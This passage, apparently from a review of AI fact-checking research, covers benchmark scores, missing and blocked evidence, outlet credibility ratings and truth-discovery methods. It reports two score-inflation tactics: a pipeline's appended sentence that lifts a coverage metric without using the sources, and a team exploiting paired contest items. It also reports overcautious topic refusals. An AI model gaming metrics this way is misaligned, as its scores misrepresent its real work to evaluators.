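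*A Verdict-Anchored Pipeline for Generating Fact-Checking Articles* (Truong and Tian, 2026) describes a system that came third among nine teams using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. It scored 0.295 out of 1 on *entailment*, one of the measures used, which is how far the machine-written article supports what professional fact-checkers wrote. The organisers' baseline, which used GPT-5-mini, scored 0.298. In Truong and Tian's own trials, giving the model the official verdict raised entailment only from 0.298 to 0.311 over a plain prompt. So these models did not reproduce the fact-checkers' argument even when they had the verdict and the sources, although an article could make a good case with a different argument and still score low.

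The system's overall score was much better than the baseline's because of *evidence coverage*, the share of the supplied sources that the article cites. The system scored 0.90 on this measure and the baseline scored 0.33. Part of the system's score came from a sentence that the program added at the end, listing the sources it had found empty or irrelevant. Truong and Tian say they designed this sentence to raise the score, and that it doesn't mean the model used those sources.

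The premise articles were hard to work with. In a sample of 200 claims, each had between 2 and 94 articles, with a median of 6. Some files contained only menus, cookie notices or paywall messages. The longest had more than 148,000 words, which would still fit in a million-token window. But the baseline used only the first 4,000 characters of each source, and Truong and Tian's program selected a few sentences from each group of similar documents. The low entailment scores are therefore weak evidence of what a leading model could do with all the premise articles in its window.

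### A 96 percent score that needs explaining

The strongest results with supplied evidence come from SciClaimEval, a 2026 contest in checking claims from scientific papers against a table or figure. The organisers created false cases by altering the evidence and leaving the claim unchanged. A claim might appear once with the original table, for which the correct verdict is "supported", and once with a copy in which some numbers have changed, for which it is "refuted". The main score, *pair accuracy*, is the share of these pairs for which a system gets both verdicts right.

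In *SciTrue*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the verdicts of several models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reached a pair accuracy of 96.2 percent on the development claims. In the official test, where the team could not see the answers, their entries scored between 98.2 and 98.4 percent and came first or tied for first in every category.

Those scores depend on the structure of the contest. Both items in a pair contain the same claim, so the team could find the pairs by matching the text. It then labelled whichever version the models rated higher as "supported" and the other as "refuted", which the contest rules allowed. Comparing the two versions instead of judging each item separately raised the score of an earlier combination of models from 73.0 percent to 93.5 percent.

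An editor with a single article has no second copy with one number changed. The scores for separate judgements are a better guide to how a checker would do, and they are much lower:

| Model | Macro F1 (out of 100) | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.3 | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5 | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.5 | 69.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.5 | 69.9% |
| o4-mini | 82.9 | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.9 | 67.6% |
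| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.5 | 45.2% |

Every model received the same evidence, so the differences are due to the models. The gap between a small open model and the best commercial one is large, but o4-mini, a 2025 model, is less than four F1 points behind Claude Fable 5.

Bao and colleagues argue that most of the remaining errors are unavoidable. In many of them, the organisers had swapped the labels in a chart's legend, which leaves the chart looking normal. This argument isn't convincing. Either the swap makes the chart contradict the claim, which a careful reader can see, or "refuted" is the wrong verdict. Some of the contest's verdicts do seem to be wrong, since the organisers agreed to remove several cases that the team had reported.

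### What newer models do with search

DeVerna and colleagues' results for Gemini are out of date. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash got about one in 22 questions on emerging news wrong, while GPT-5 got about one in seven wrong. The models were answering factual questions rather than rating claims, but search also improved the Gemini models on the claims in VeriTaS.

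Without help, newer models still make many mistakes on political and viral claims. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini scored how misleading PolitiFact claims were. At the best reported threshold, its scores separated true and mostly true claims from false and mostly false ones with a macro F1 of 0.73. The model caught 91 percent of the false claims but recognised only 66 percent of the true ones. In *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026), seven commercial models labelled 800 claims true or false. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 68 to 70 percent of the true claims false, though Gemini 3.8 Flash did considerably better.

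*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without search on six sets of claims. Its system, also called OpenFC, is Qwen3-8B trained further to decide what to search for, which pages to open and when to stop. The table shows accuracy on AVeriTeC, accuracy on HealthFC (a set of health claims), and average accuracy across all six sets.

| System | AVeriTeC | HealthFC | Average of six sets |
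|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no search | 53% | 61% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4, with search | 77% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, no search | 48% | 41% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B, with search | 58% | 30% | 51% |
| OpenFC, with search | 75% | 57% | 70% |

Search helped GPT-5.4 a great deal on AVeriTeC, where without search it was less accurate than if it had always answered "refuted". On the health claims, search made both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B less accurate. GPT-5.4 may have found some published rulings because it used OpenAI's own search, while the two Qwen systems used a search tool that blocked fact-checking sites and pages newer than the claim.

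The two Qwen systems had the same tools, so the difference between them comes from training. Giving the untrained model a search tool raised its average accuracy by 8 points, and training it to use the tool added another 20. Some of the gain from training came from practice on similar claims, since three of the six sets supplied training examples. On the other three sets, search raised the average from 39 to 42 percent, and training raised it to 57 percent. In this case, improving the model helped more than giving it access to the web, and an 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-5.4.

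The VeriTaS results also show that the effects of sources and models are hard to separate. Claude Opus 4.6's error was a little over half of GPT-4o's without search, but less than a quarter when both used the same search tool, because only the better model could use the retrieved pages.

The value of better sources also depends on when they were published. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) took the web pages that come with AVeriTeC's claims, removed those from fact-checking sites, and estimated when the rest were published. They then gave Qwen3-14B different sets of these pages for 2,513 claims that were either true or false. The model was right on 75.3 percent of the claims with no evidence, 78.2 percent with pages that demonstrably existed when the claim appeared, and 84.4 percent with all the pages. So about two thirds of the gain came from pages that were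 newer than the claim or that Lu and Setiawan couldn't date.

For 54 percent of the claims, no page found was definitely older than the claim. Adding the newer and undated pages raised accuracy by 9 points on these claims and by only 3 points on the others. Missing dates exaggerate the shortage of early evidence, since some undated pages were probably available at the time. A second set of claims, about numbers, showed no such effect because nearly all of its evidence was older than the claims. Still, a checker that looks at a viral post on its first day will often lack the documents that helped models score well on AVeriTeC.

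## Why is there often nothing reliable to check against?

Professional fact-checkers or hired annotators had settled nearly all the claims in the tests described so far before any model judged them. Few claims in news articles and forum posts have been settled this way. Often nobody has written down the facts that would settle a claim, or the checker cannot open the document that contains them.

### What fact-checkers have already covered

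Many fact-checking organisations attach a machine-readable summary to each article in the ClaimReview format, giving the claim, the rating, the date and sometimes a link to the post where the claim appeared. To build VeriTaS, Rothermel and colleagues collected about 398,000 of these reviews, which 848 publishers had released between January 2016 and March 2026. That is about 106 a day worldwide, roughly the number of sentences in five pages of text. They dropped 16 percent because the publishers belonged to neither the International Fact-Checking Network nor the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, two associations that set standards for fact-checkers.

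The archive is useful for rumours that come back, but it can hardly ever confirm a claim, because only 0.3 percent of its reviews, about a thousand in ten years, found the claim true. If a checker finds a review of a claim, the claim is almost certainly false or misleading. It learns almost nothing from finding no review, because fact-checkers won't publish one to confirm a claim like "St. Brendan's is the only hospital in Marren County."

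Matching a post to a review can also be hard. Only 13.3 percent of the reviews linked to the place where the claim appeared. The claim text is often a fragment, or it reveals the verdict or opens with words like "Social media posts claiming".

The number of new reviews rose until the first quarter of 2025 and then fell. That year, Meta ended the programme that had paid American organisations to check posts on its platforms, and Google stopped showing fact-check labels in its search results. The timing is consistent with these changes reducing fact-checking, as are the project closures in the Duke Reporters' Lab census. But fact-checking may have declined less than the number of reviews suggests. Without a label in Google's results, organisations have less reason to add ClaimReview data to their articles, so some new fact-checks may be on the web but missing from the archive.

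### News that is hours old

For a new event, there may be no record at all. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, had GPT-4o and a Chinese model, GLM-4, write 92 news stories that contained errors. Some events were invented, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts, and others were real but had the wrong date or place. The researchers split the stories into claims and checked each one by hand. Of the 697 claims from GPT-4o's stories, 165 were true. GPT-4o then judged these 697 claims itself, first from stored knowledge and then with Google results.

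| GPT-4o's verdict | True claims, no search | True claims, with search | False claims, no search | False claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 87% | 68% | 39% | 72% |
| Wrong | 2% | 15% | 5% | 13% |
| None | 11% | 18% | 56% | 16% |

Search cut the share of claims without a verdict from 45 to 16 percent but raised the share of wrong verdicts from 5 to 13 percent. On the true claims, it did more harm than good. Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results and 27 to bad reasoning.

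In the other 10 cases, the search had found nothing. Google returned no results for 114 of the claims, and GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. It was right on 64, but three quarters of the claims were false, and Yao and colleagues suspect that the empty list prompted GPT-4o to guess "false". In a newspaper, where most claims are true, guessing "false" would produce mostly false alarms.

GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer chatbots are much better at finding fresh news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six of them in February 2026 on multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had published the same day, and four got more than 90 percent right. On one day's questions, however, the chatbots' average accuracy fell from 87 percent to about 71 percent when they had to answer in their own words. The test also only measured whether a chatbot could find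 what a major outlet had already reported, while an editor wants to know whether a report about the Quay Street fire is right.

A test by the British charity Full Fact (2026) shows how much chatbots depend on someone having already checked a claim. Its journalists asked chatbots about fakes and false claims circulating online, before and after publishing their own articles on them. The table covers four items on which at least one chatbot was wrong both times.

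| Item | Wrong before the fact-check | Still wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video of a September 2025 march, said to show one in May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
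| AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |

The chatbots gave 12 wrong answers on these items before the articles came out and 5 afterwards. Across all the items, Full Fact lists more than three times as many mistakes from before the articles as from after. It lists only mistakes, so the error rate is unknown, and other outlets' coverage may have helped too. Still, the articles evidently did not reach every chatbot. In one case, Grok first attributed an invented remark about Britain to Zohran Mamdani, then after the fact-check denied that he was the mayor of New York.

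People used Grok in the same way on X during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material, and at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh, a Persian-language service. ASL19 analysed only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its sample can't show how often Grok was right about claims that fact-checkers had not already checked.

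Records also go out of date. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as applying to all of it.

### Subjects that few people write about

An old and stable fact can be just as hard to check if few people have written about it. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) measured how quickly the evidence runs out. GPT-5-mini wrote roughly a million encyclopedia articles from stored knowledge alone, starting with the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then covering the subjects that article linked to, and so on. From the articles on 2,010 of these subjects, a second model extracted about ten claims each, 20,092 in all, and compared them with Wikipedia or, if Wikipedia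 had no article, with pages from 133 selected websites.

| Distance from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 links | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 links | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random sample | 57% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

As the subjects became more obscure, the share of supported claims fell from 94 to 56 percent, but the share of refuted claims never rose above 2 percent. These figures don't show whether the model asserted more falsehoods about obscure subjects, though Saeed and Razniewski conclude that it did not. At six links out, anywhere from 56 to 99 percent of claims could be true, because the evidence neither supports nor refutes most of the rest. Models are also more likely to invent things about subjects they know little about, and some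 of the subjects may themselves be invented. Elsewhere in the paper, Saeed and Razniewski concede that the evidence cannot separate rare knowledge from plausible fabrication.

The number of claims that end up as "not enough information" depends partly on how thoroughly the checker searches. Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left the other six unsettled. The selected websites supported five of those six. The audit's searches used only the subject's name and covered at most three web pages per subject, so a more thorough search would probably have settled more claims. But for 28 percent of the subjects missing from Wikipedia, the selected websites had nothing usable.

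The "refuted" verdicts were also less reliable than the others. In *LLMpedia*, the companion methods paper, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had a person recheck 99 of the Wikipedia-based verdicts, 33 of each type. The person judged only 24 of the 99 claims to be refuted, so at least nine of the model's 33 refutations were wrong.

A checker can wrongly refute a claim by relying on a source about nearly the same subject. In the test on same-day news, a BBC article in Hindi put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent and answered 10. A checker with the same search tool could find that site and mark the BBC's figure as refuted. About a third of the errors in that test came from a related source with different details. In another 39 percent, the chatbot found too little relevant material or none, most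 often on questions about local details and little-known names.

### What an empty search shows

A checker that treats missing evidence as evidence against a claim, as Factually seems to have done with the story of the Chicago pastor, will reject many true claims. But an empty search does sometimes count against a claim. If a fire had driven 60 people out of their homes last month, somebody would have reported it.

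Suppose that a claim has probability p of being true before the search, that the search would find a record with probability r if the claim is true, and that a false claim leaves no record. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the claim is true becomes

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

The table uses p = 0.8 and invented values of r.

| Claim and time of search | r | Probability after an empty search |
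|---|---|---|
| Quay Street fire, a week later | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Quay Street fire, one hour later | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| How one triage worker logged scooter falls in 2024 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Finding nothing after a week makes the report of the fire much less likely to be true, but it doesn't change how likely the triage worker's claim is. In practice, r is hard to estimate. Saeed and Razniewski's figures suggest that it falls quickly for obscure subjects, and it is probably low for local news too. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o without search, it failed to give a correct verdict with a correct explanation on 39 percent of the claims from national and international stories and 80 percent of those from local ones.

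For first-hand testimony in forum posts, r is often close to zero. If an anonymous poster writes "I do triage at St. Brendan's", the hospital's payroll records could show whether this is true, but a checker would have to identify the poster to use them, and that might get the poster fired.

Original work may have no other source to check against. If a forum user requests the hospital's data and works out that injuries rose by 9 percent, from 640 to 700, no other source will confirm the figure, because nobody else has done the calculation. A checker can still redo the arithmetic, compare the inputs with the data the user posted, and run any code. It can often test the reasoning this way even when it can't corroborate the result.

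### Records that a checker cannot open

Some evidence exists online, but automated programs are not allowed to fetch it. Websites use a file called robots.txt to list which programs may fetch their pages. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared these files on reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0 percent of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler from the whole site, compared with 9.1 percent of the misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the reputable sites kept adding restrictions, while the misinformation sites hardly changed theirs.

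If a search starts with 100 reputable and 100 unreliable sites and, in the worst case, every site with a ban bars the same crawler, a checker that relies on that crawler can read 40 of the reputable sites and 91 of the unreliable ones. The real imbalance is smaller, because a site may bar a company's training crawler and admit the one that serves its search tool. The data are also a year and a half old. It is still worrying that reputable sites block crawlers more often, particularly since propagandists have every reason to admit them.

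A ban on crawlers matters less when other outlets repeat the story. The BBC restricts crawlers and has threatened AI companies with legal action. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the same-day news test, reports that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Claude still got 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions right, so it must have found most of the facts elsewhere. Grok's higher rate may be because it follows such bans less strictly. In a test by the security company DataDome, one request to Grok to fetch a page set off 16 requests from 12 internet addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok. When only one county newspaper has covered a story, a model that can't access that newspaper may have no other source.

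Dead links and paywalls remove more evidence. When Rothermel and colleagues tried to download the original posts behind the fact-checks, they had to drop 52.8 percent of the fact-checks because they could retrieve no post. That figure overstates how much has disappeared from the web, because they also skipped long videos and their download success rate improved markedly in early 2026 after they upgraded their software. Only about 4 percent of the fact-checkers' own articles were inaccessible. Paywalls and blocks were among the ten most common reasons for dropping an item.

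Archived copies help, and nearly 40 percent of the posts that Rothermel and colleagues identified had one. But two services, Perma.cc and Archive.today, held about 80 percent of those copies, so losing either service would remove a large share of them.

Crawlers can't reach unpublished documents, such as the hospital's memo on scooter categories, but a reporter can phone the hospital or file a records request.

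### When to give no verdict

Suppose a right verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and "not enough information" scores 0. A verdict that is right with probability p then scores p − c(1 − p) on average, so giving one pays only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, a checker should answer whenever it is more than 50 percent sure. If a mistake does nine times as much harm, it should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. A false public correction, like the one OpenErrata's critic complained about, is probably closer to the second case. When every test claim is either true or false, plain accuracy penalizes a mistake no more than an abstention, so any guess beats abstaining. VeriTaS is better because its squared error makes a definite "true" or "false" worse than "not enough information" unless the checker is more than 75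 percent sure. But only 94 of its 25,000 claims have "not enough information" as the reference verdict, too few to show whether models abstain when they should.

Chatbots used to decline questions more often. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Google's Gemini often refused to answer questions about the 2024 British election, while ChatGPT-4o generally answered. Gemini's refusals reflected caution about the topic and had little to do with whether good evidence existed.

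A NewsGuard audit, summarised in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, shows the change most clearly. In August 2024, chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of prompts about controversial news and repeated false claims in 18 percent. A year later, with live web access, they declined none and repeated false claims in 35 percent. Fewer refusals explain only part of the rise, because the share of answered prompts with false claims also rose, from 26 percent (18 out of 69) to 35 percent. Either the prompts they had previously refused were harder, or the live web supplied bad sources.

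The same-day news test directly measured whether chatbots would decline to answer. For four days, the testers changed one fact in questions about real events and added "Insufficient information to answer" as a sixth option. In one question, they wrote that all nine people missing after an avalanche near Lake Tahoe had been found dead, then asked who the six survivors were. One option was the article's description of the victims. The table shows how often each chatbot's reasoning pointed out the false premise, and how often its final answer was right, on 100 questions.

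| Chatbot | Pointed out the false premise | Right final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

All four chatbots had scored between 88 and 96 percent on the ordinary questions. Gemini and Claude often noticed that something was wrong but still chose a wrong option. A fact-checker that did this would give a confident verdict with a doubtful justification. The testers designed the questions to mislead, and newer versions of all four chatbots have since come out, so the scores do not predict performance in ordinary use. They still matter for fact-checking because any claim under review may be false, and GPT-5 accepted false premises 64 percent of the time in this test.

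Models also abstain too often in some settings, as the larger Qwen model and GPT-5.2 did in the tests with supplied evidence. A general instruction to be more careful would make that worse. It may be better to have the checker state what kind of evidence it would expect to find if the claim were true, and whether it looked where that evidence would be.

"Not enough information" is also more useful with a reason attached. An hour after the fire, the reason is that reports may still come, so the checker can run again the next morning. If an article is paywalled, a reader with a subscription may be able to open it. For the scooter statistic, the checker would ideally explain that the county's report supports the 40 percent figure, that a forum poster disputes how the hospital counted falls before 2025, and that the hospital's intake codes for 2024 would settle the dispute. An editor could then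 ask the hospital for the codes.

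## How can a checker decide which sources to trust?

When documents contradict one another, the easiest rule for a checker is to side with the majority, but this works only if the writers got their information independently.

### Counting reports and counting origins

Suppose every source answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time. Each report then favours its answer by odds of 4 to 1, and if the sources are independent, their odds multiply. Five reports that a claim is true give odds of 4⁵ = 1,024 to 1 in its favour, and two reports that it is false give 4² = 16 to 1 against it. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, the seven reports together make the odds 64 to 1 in its favour, a probability of about 98 percent.

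Now suppose that the five outlets all copied one news agency story without checking it. Their reports then count as only one, which favours the claim 4 to 1. The other two reports still count against it 16 to 1, so the combined odds are 1 to 4. The same seven reports now give the claim a probability of only 20 percent.

A full context window makes this mistake worse. Outlets reprint an agency story many times, while a local correction may appear once, so a wider search tends to add more copies than independent sources. With 20 copies against the two dissenting reports, a checker that counts every document calculates odds of 4¹⁸ to 1, or about 69 billion to 1, in favour of the agency story, when the correct odds are still 1 to 4. A filter against near-identical text, like the one in the system that won FEVER 8, limits the problem, but it can miss agency stories that outlets rewrite in their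 own words.

Sources can also share an origin without copying each other. In Marren County, the health department's and the insurance regulator's counts both relied on one hospital's categories.

### Ratings of whole outlets

The 80 percent above was invented, and a real checker needs an estimate of each source's accuracy. The most common substitute is a rating of the outlet. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, the company's journalists judge each news site on nine criteria, and a site gets either all the points for a criterion or none.

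| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish much false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
| Keeps news and opinion apart | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owner and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers | 5 |

A careful two-person county news site that publishes no corrections and names neither its owner, its editor nor its writers would lose 30 points and score 70, which puts it in the band "credible with exceptions". A polished site that regularly publishes false stories but passes everything else would score 78 and count as "generally credible". In practice, it would usually also lose the 18 points for responsible reporting because of the false stories, leaving it with 60, in the same band as the careful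 site. The score is a reasonable guide to professional habits, but it only partly measures how often a site is right.

Complexity Science Hub, an Austrian research institute, announced a study that found no bias against conservative outlets in NewsGuard's ratings. One of the researchers explained that small, highly partisan sites score low because they tend to lack editorial practices and transparency. Not everyone accepts the ratings. In *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), the technology news site Techdirt sides firmly with NewsGuard in the company's lawsuit against the Federal Trade Commission. By October 2026 the case had reached a federal appeals court, where judges asked what harm the agency had done to the company, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

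Experts mostly agree about which outlets are better than others. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement. It then merged the sets into one score for each of 11,520 sites, using statistical estimates to fill in missing ratings. Individual sites can still get very different ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the site Common Dreams got 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers.

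The raters are not fully independent either. *Consensus Credibility Scores*, from the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, combines 28 lists of sites. One, the Czech list Nelež, draws partly on two of the others. Another, Lin and colleagues' merged score, already includes the Media Bias/Fact Check ratings that Science Feedback counts separately. Some of the agreement among the lists therefore comes from counting the same judgement twice.

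The bigger limitation is that a rating of a whole site is weak evidence about a single claim. Lin and colleagues point out that low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press articles, which are as accurate there as anywhere else. Conversely, the BBC appears more than 100 times in Science Feedback's database of pages with disputed content, partly because it publishes so much and partly because its guests aren't bound by its editorial rules. Science Feedback corrects for a site's traffic when scoring it, which makes the BBC's score fairer but doesn't help a reader judge any one of those pages.

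Many documents have no rating. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found a NewsGuard score for only 16 percent of the posts that contained links, though many of the other links probably didn't lead to news. NewsGuard doesn't score platforms that mainly host users' own posts. Science Feedback also leaves social media out of its counts of disputed pages, because it considers a single score for so many different writers meaningless. The triage worker's forum post would therefore have no rating, while the county report and the articles that repeat it probably would.

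### Estimating accuracy from what sources claim

*Truth discovery* methods can work without outside ratings. They estimate how accurate a source is from its claims, and how probable a claim is from the sources that make it. Each estimate depends on the other, so the program starts with a guess and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, explain a version that they had first published in 2009. Suppose that a question has one true answer and n possible false ones, all equally likely as mistakes. A source S with accuracy A gets the weight

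w(S) = nA / (1 − A).

The probability that an answer is true is the product of the weights of the sources that give it, divided by the sum of these products over all n + 1 possible answers. An answer that no source gives has a product of 1. A source's new accuracy is then the average probability of the answers it gave.

For a yes-or-no question, n is 1, and a source with an accuracy of 0.8 gets a weight of 4, the same as the odds used above. If there are ten possible wrong answers, the weight is 40, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake when many are possible.

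Dong and colleagues illustrate the method with five sources that list where five computer scientists work. Source 1 is right about all of them.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
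| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

With only the first three sources, n = 5 and a starting accuracy of 0.8 for each, all three get a weight of 20. Each gives a different answer for Carey, so each answer has a probability of 0.32. At least two sources agree on each of the other four researchers, and averaging the probabilities of each source's answers gives new accuracies of 0.83, 0.65 and 0.47. The weights become 24, 9 and 4.5. In the second round, the probability of UC Irvine, Source 1's answer for Carey, rises to 0.59, while AT&T falls to 0.23 and BEA to 0.11. Source 1 gets the most weight on Carey because the other sources usually agree with it about the other researchers.

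This fails when Sources 4 and 5 are included, because they copied their lists from Source 3, and Source 5 added an error of its own. A majority vote among all five sources gets Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. Repeating the two steps makes the result worse. Because the lists from Sources 3, 4 and 5 mostly match, their estimated accuracy rises while Source 1's falls.

### Finding copies through shared mistakes

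Two accurate sources will often agree even if neither has seen the other, so agreement alone isn't evidence of copying. A shared mistake is much stronger evidence. Dong and colleagues compare how likely each kind of match would be if the sources were independent with how likely it would be if one had copied from the other. The table applies their formulas to two sources with accuracies of 0.8, ten possible false answers per question, and a copier that takes 80 percent of its answers from the other source.

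| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | × 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.004 | 0.16 | × 40 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | × 0.2 |

One shared mistake is as much evidence of copying as 20 shared correct answers. The mistakes aren't known in advance, so in each round the program estimates together which sources copied, which claims are true and how accurate each source is.

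The program then discounts the copies. If it puts the probability at 100 percent that five reports copy one another at the 80 percent rate, the first counts as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on, because each has a 20 percent chance of being independent of any given earlier one. Together the five count as about 1.25 votes. In the opening example, that makes the odds for the claim 4^1.25 to 16, or about 1 to 3, close to the correct 1 to 4.

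Dong and colleagues tested the method on author lists for 1,263 computer science books from 877 online bookstores. They checked the results for 100 of the books against the names on the covers. A majority vote gave the right list for 71 percent of these, weighting votes by each store's accuracy for 79 percent, discounting copies for 83 percent, and doing both for 87 percent. Being copied often was not a sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten bookstores that the others seemed to copy most was right for 58 percent of the books.

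Bookstores each list dozens of books, so their listings overlap enough to reveal shared mistakes. News stories about one apartment fire may have only three or four facts in common, and if those are correct, there are no shared mistakes to reveal copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes this as a general weakness, because copying from a good source produces few shared mistakes. The assumption that all mistakes are equally likely also fails when a misconception is popular. The program would treat independent writers who believe the same myth as copiers, or as reliable sources if it accepts the myth as true.

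### Google's test on the whole web

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied truth discovery to web pages. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple facts, such as a person's nationality, from more than 2 billion pages. The programs made far more errors than the pages did. If a program extracted "Kenya" from a page that correctly gave Barack Obama's nationality as American, a simple method would have counted the error against the page. The group therefore estimated the reliability of the programs and the pages separately. A checker that uses a language model to extract claims can also mistake extraction errors for source errors, though probably less often.

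The group calculated trustworthiness scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. The scores had almost no relationship with PageRank, Google's measure of how many important pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15 percent by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness. Forums often scored low too. For example, an answer on Yahoo Answers said Catherine Zeta-Jones was from New Zealand, although she was born in Wales.

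The researchers also examined 100 randomly chosen sites with trust scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Most of the others failed because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films could score well by repeatedly stating that the films were in Hindi.

The approach has two gaps that matter for checking news. Three quarters of the pages had fewer than five extracted facts, too few to estimate accuracy, so the program had to pool pages from the same site. The group also didn't try to detect copying, because existing methods couldn't yet handle billions of pages.

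### Following a claim back to its first document

Truth discovery estimates from patterns which sources depend on one another. *Provenance tracing* looks for this dependence directly by following each claim through citations and links to the document where it first appeared. Forethought has sketched a tool that would do this for any claim a reader encounters. It would split documents into claims, label each one as new or taken from elsewhere, and build a tree of citations. It would then estimate the missing links and rate the reliability of every link. It would also look for circular citations, where two documents cite each other and neither has any evidence.

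In the opening example, the tool would trace the five reports to one agency story and count them once. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle but warns that errors would accumulate as a model traces a report back. A model that identifies each link correctly 95 percent of the time would trace a five-link chain correctly only 77 percent of the time.

In Marren County, a tracer would quickly connect the newspaper articles to the health department's report. It would reach the regulator's figures separately, and if it stopped there, it would count two origins. To find the shared origin, it would have to determine where each office got its records, which neither report includes. A good model might guess that both got them from St. Brendan's, since the article mentions that it is the county's only hospital.

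This suggests a procedure for a checker with a large context window. For each document, the model writes down how the author could have known the claim, such as from a press release, an interview, an agency story or the author's own observation. It then groups the documents by answer and counts each group once. No experiment described here has tested this procedure, and the model would often have to answer "unknown", but an editor could at least see its guesses.

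### When documents only seem to disagree

A checker should find out whether sources really disagree before weighing them against one another. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected 458 questions, retrieved about nine web pages for each, and had experts classify the differences between the pages.

| Relationship between the pages | Questions | What a good answer does |
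|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answers plainly |
| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combines them |
| Conflicting opinions or research findings | 115 | Describes the disagreement neutrally |
| Some pages out of date | 62 | Uses the newest figure |
| Some pages wrong | 5 | Ignores the wrong pages |

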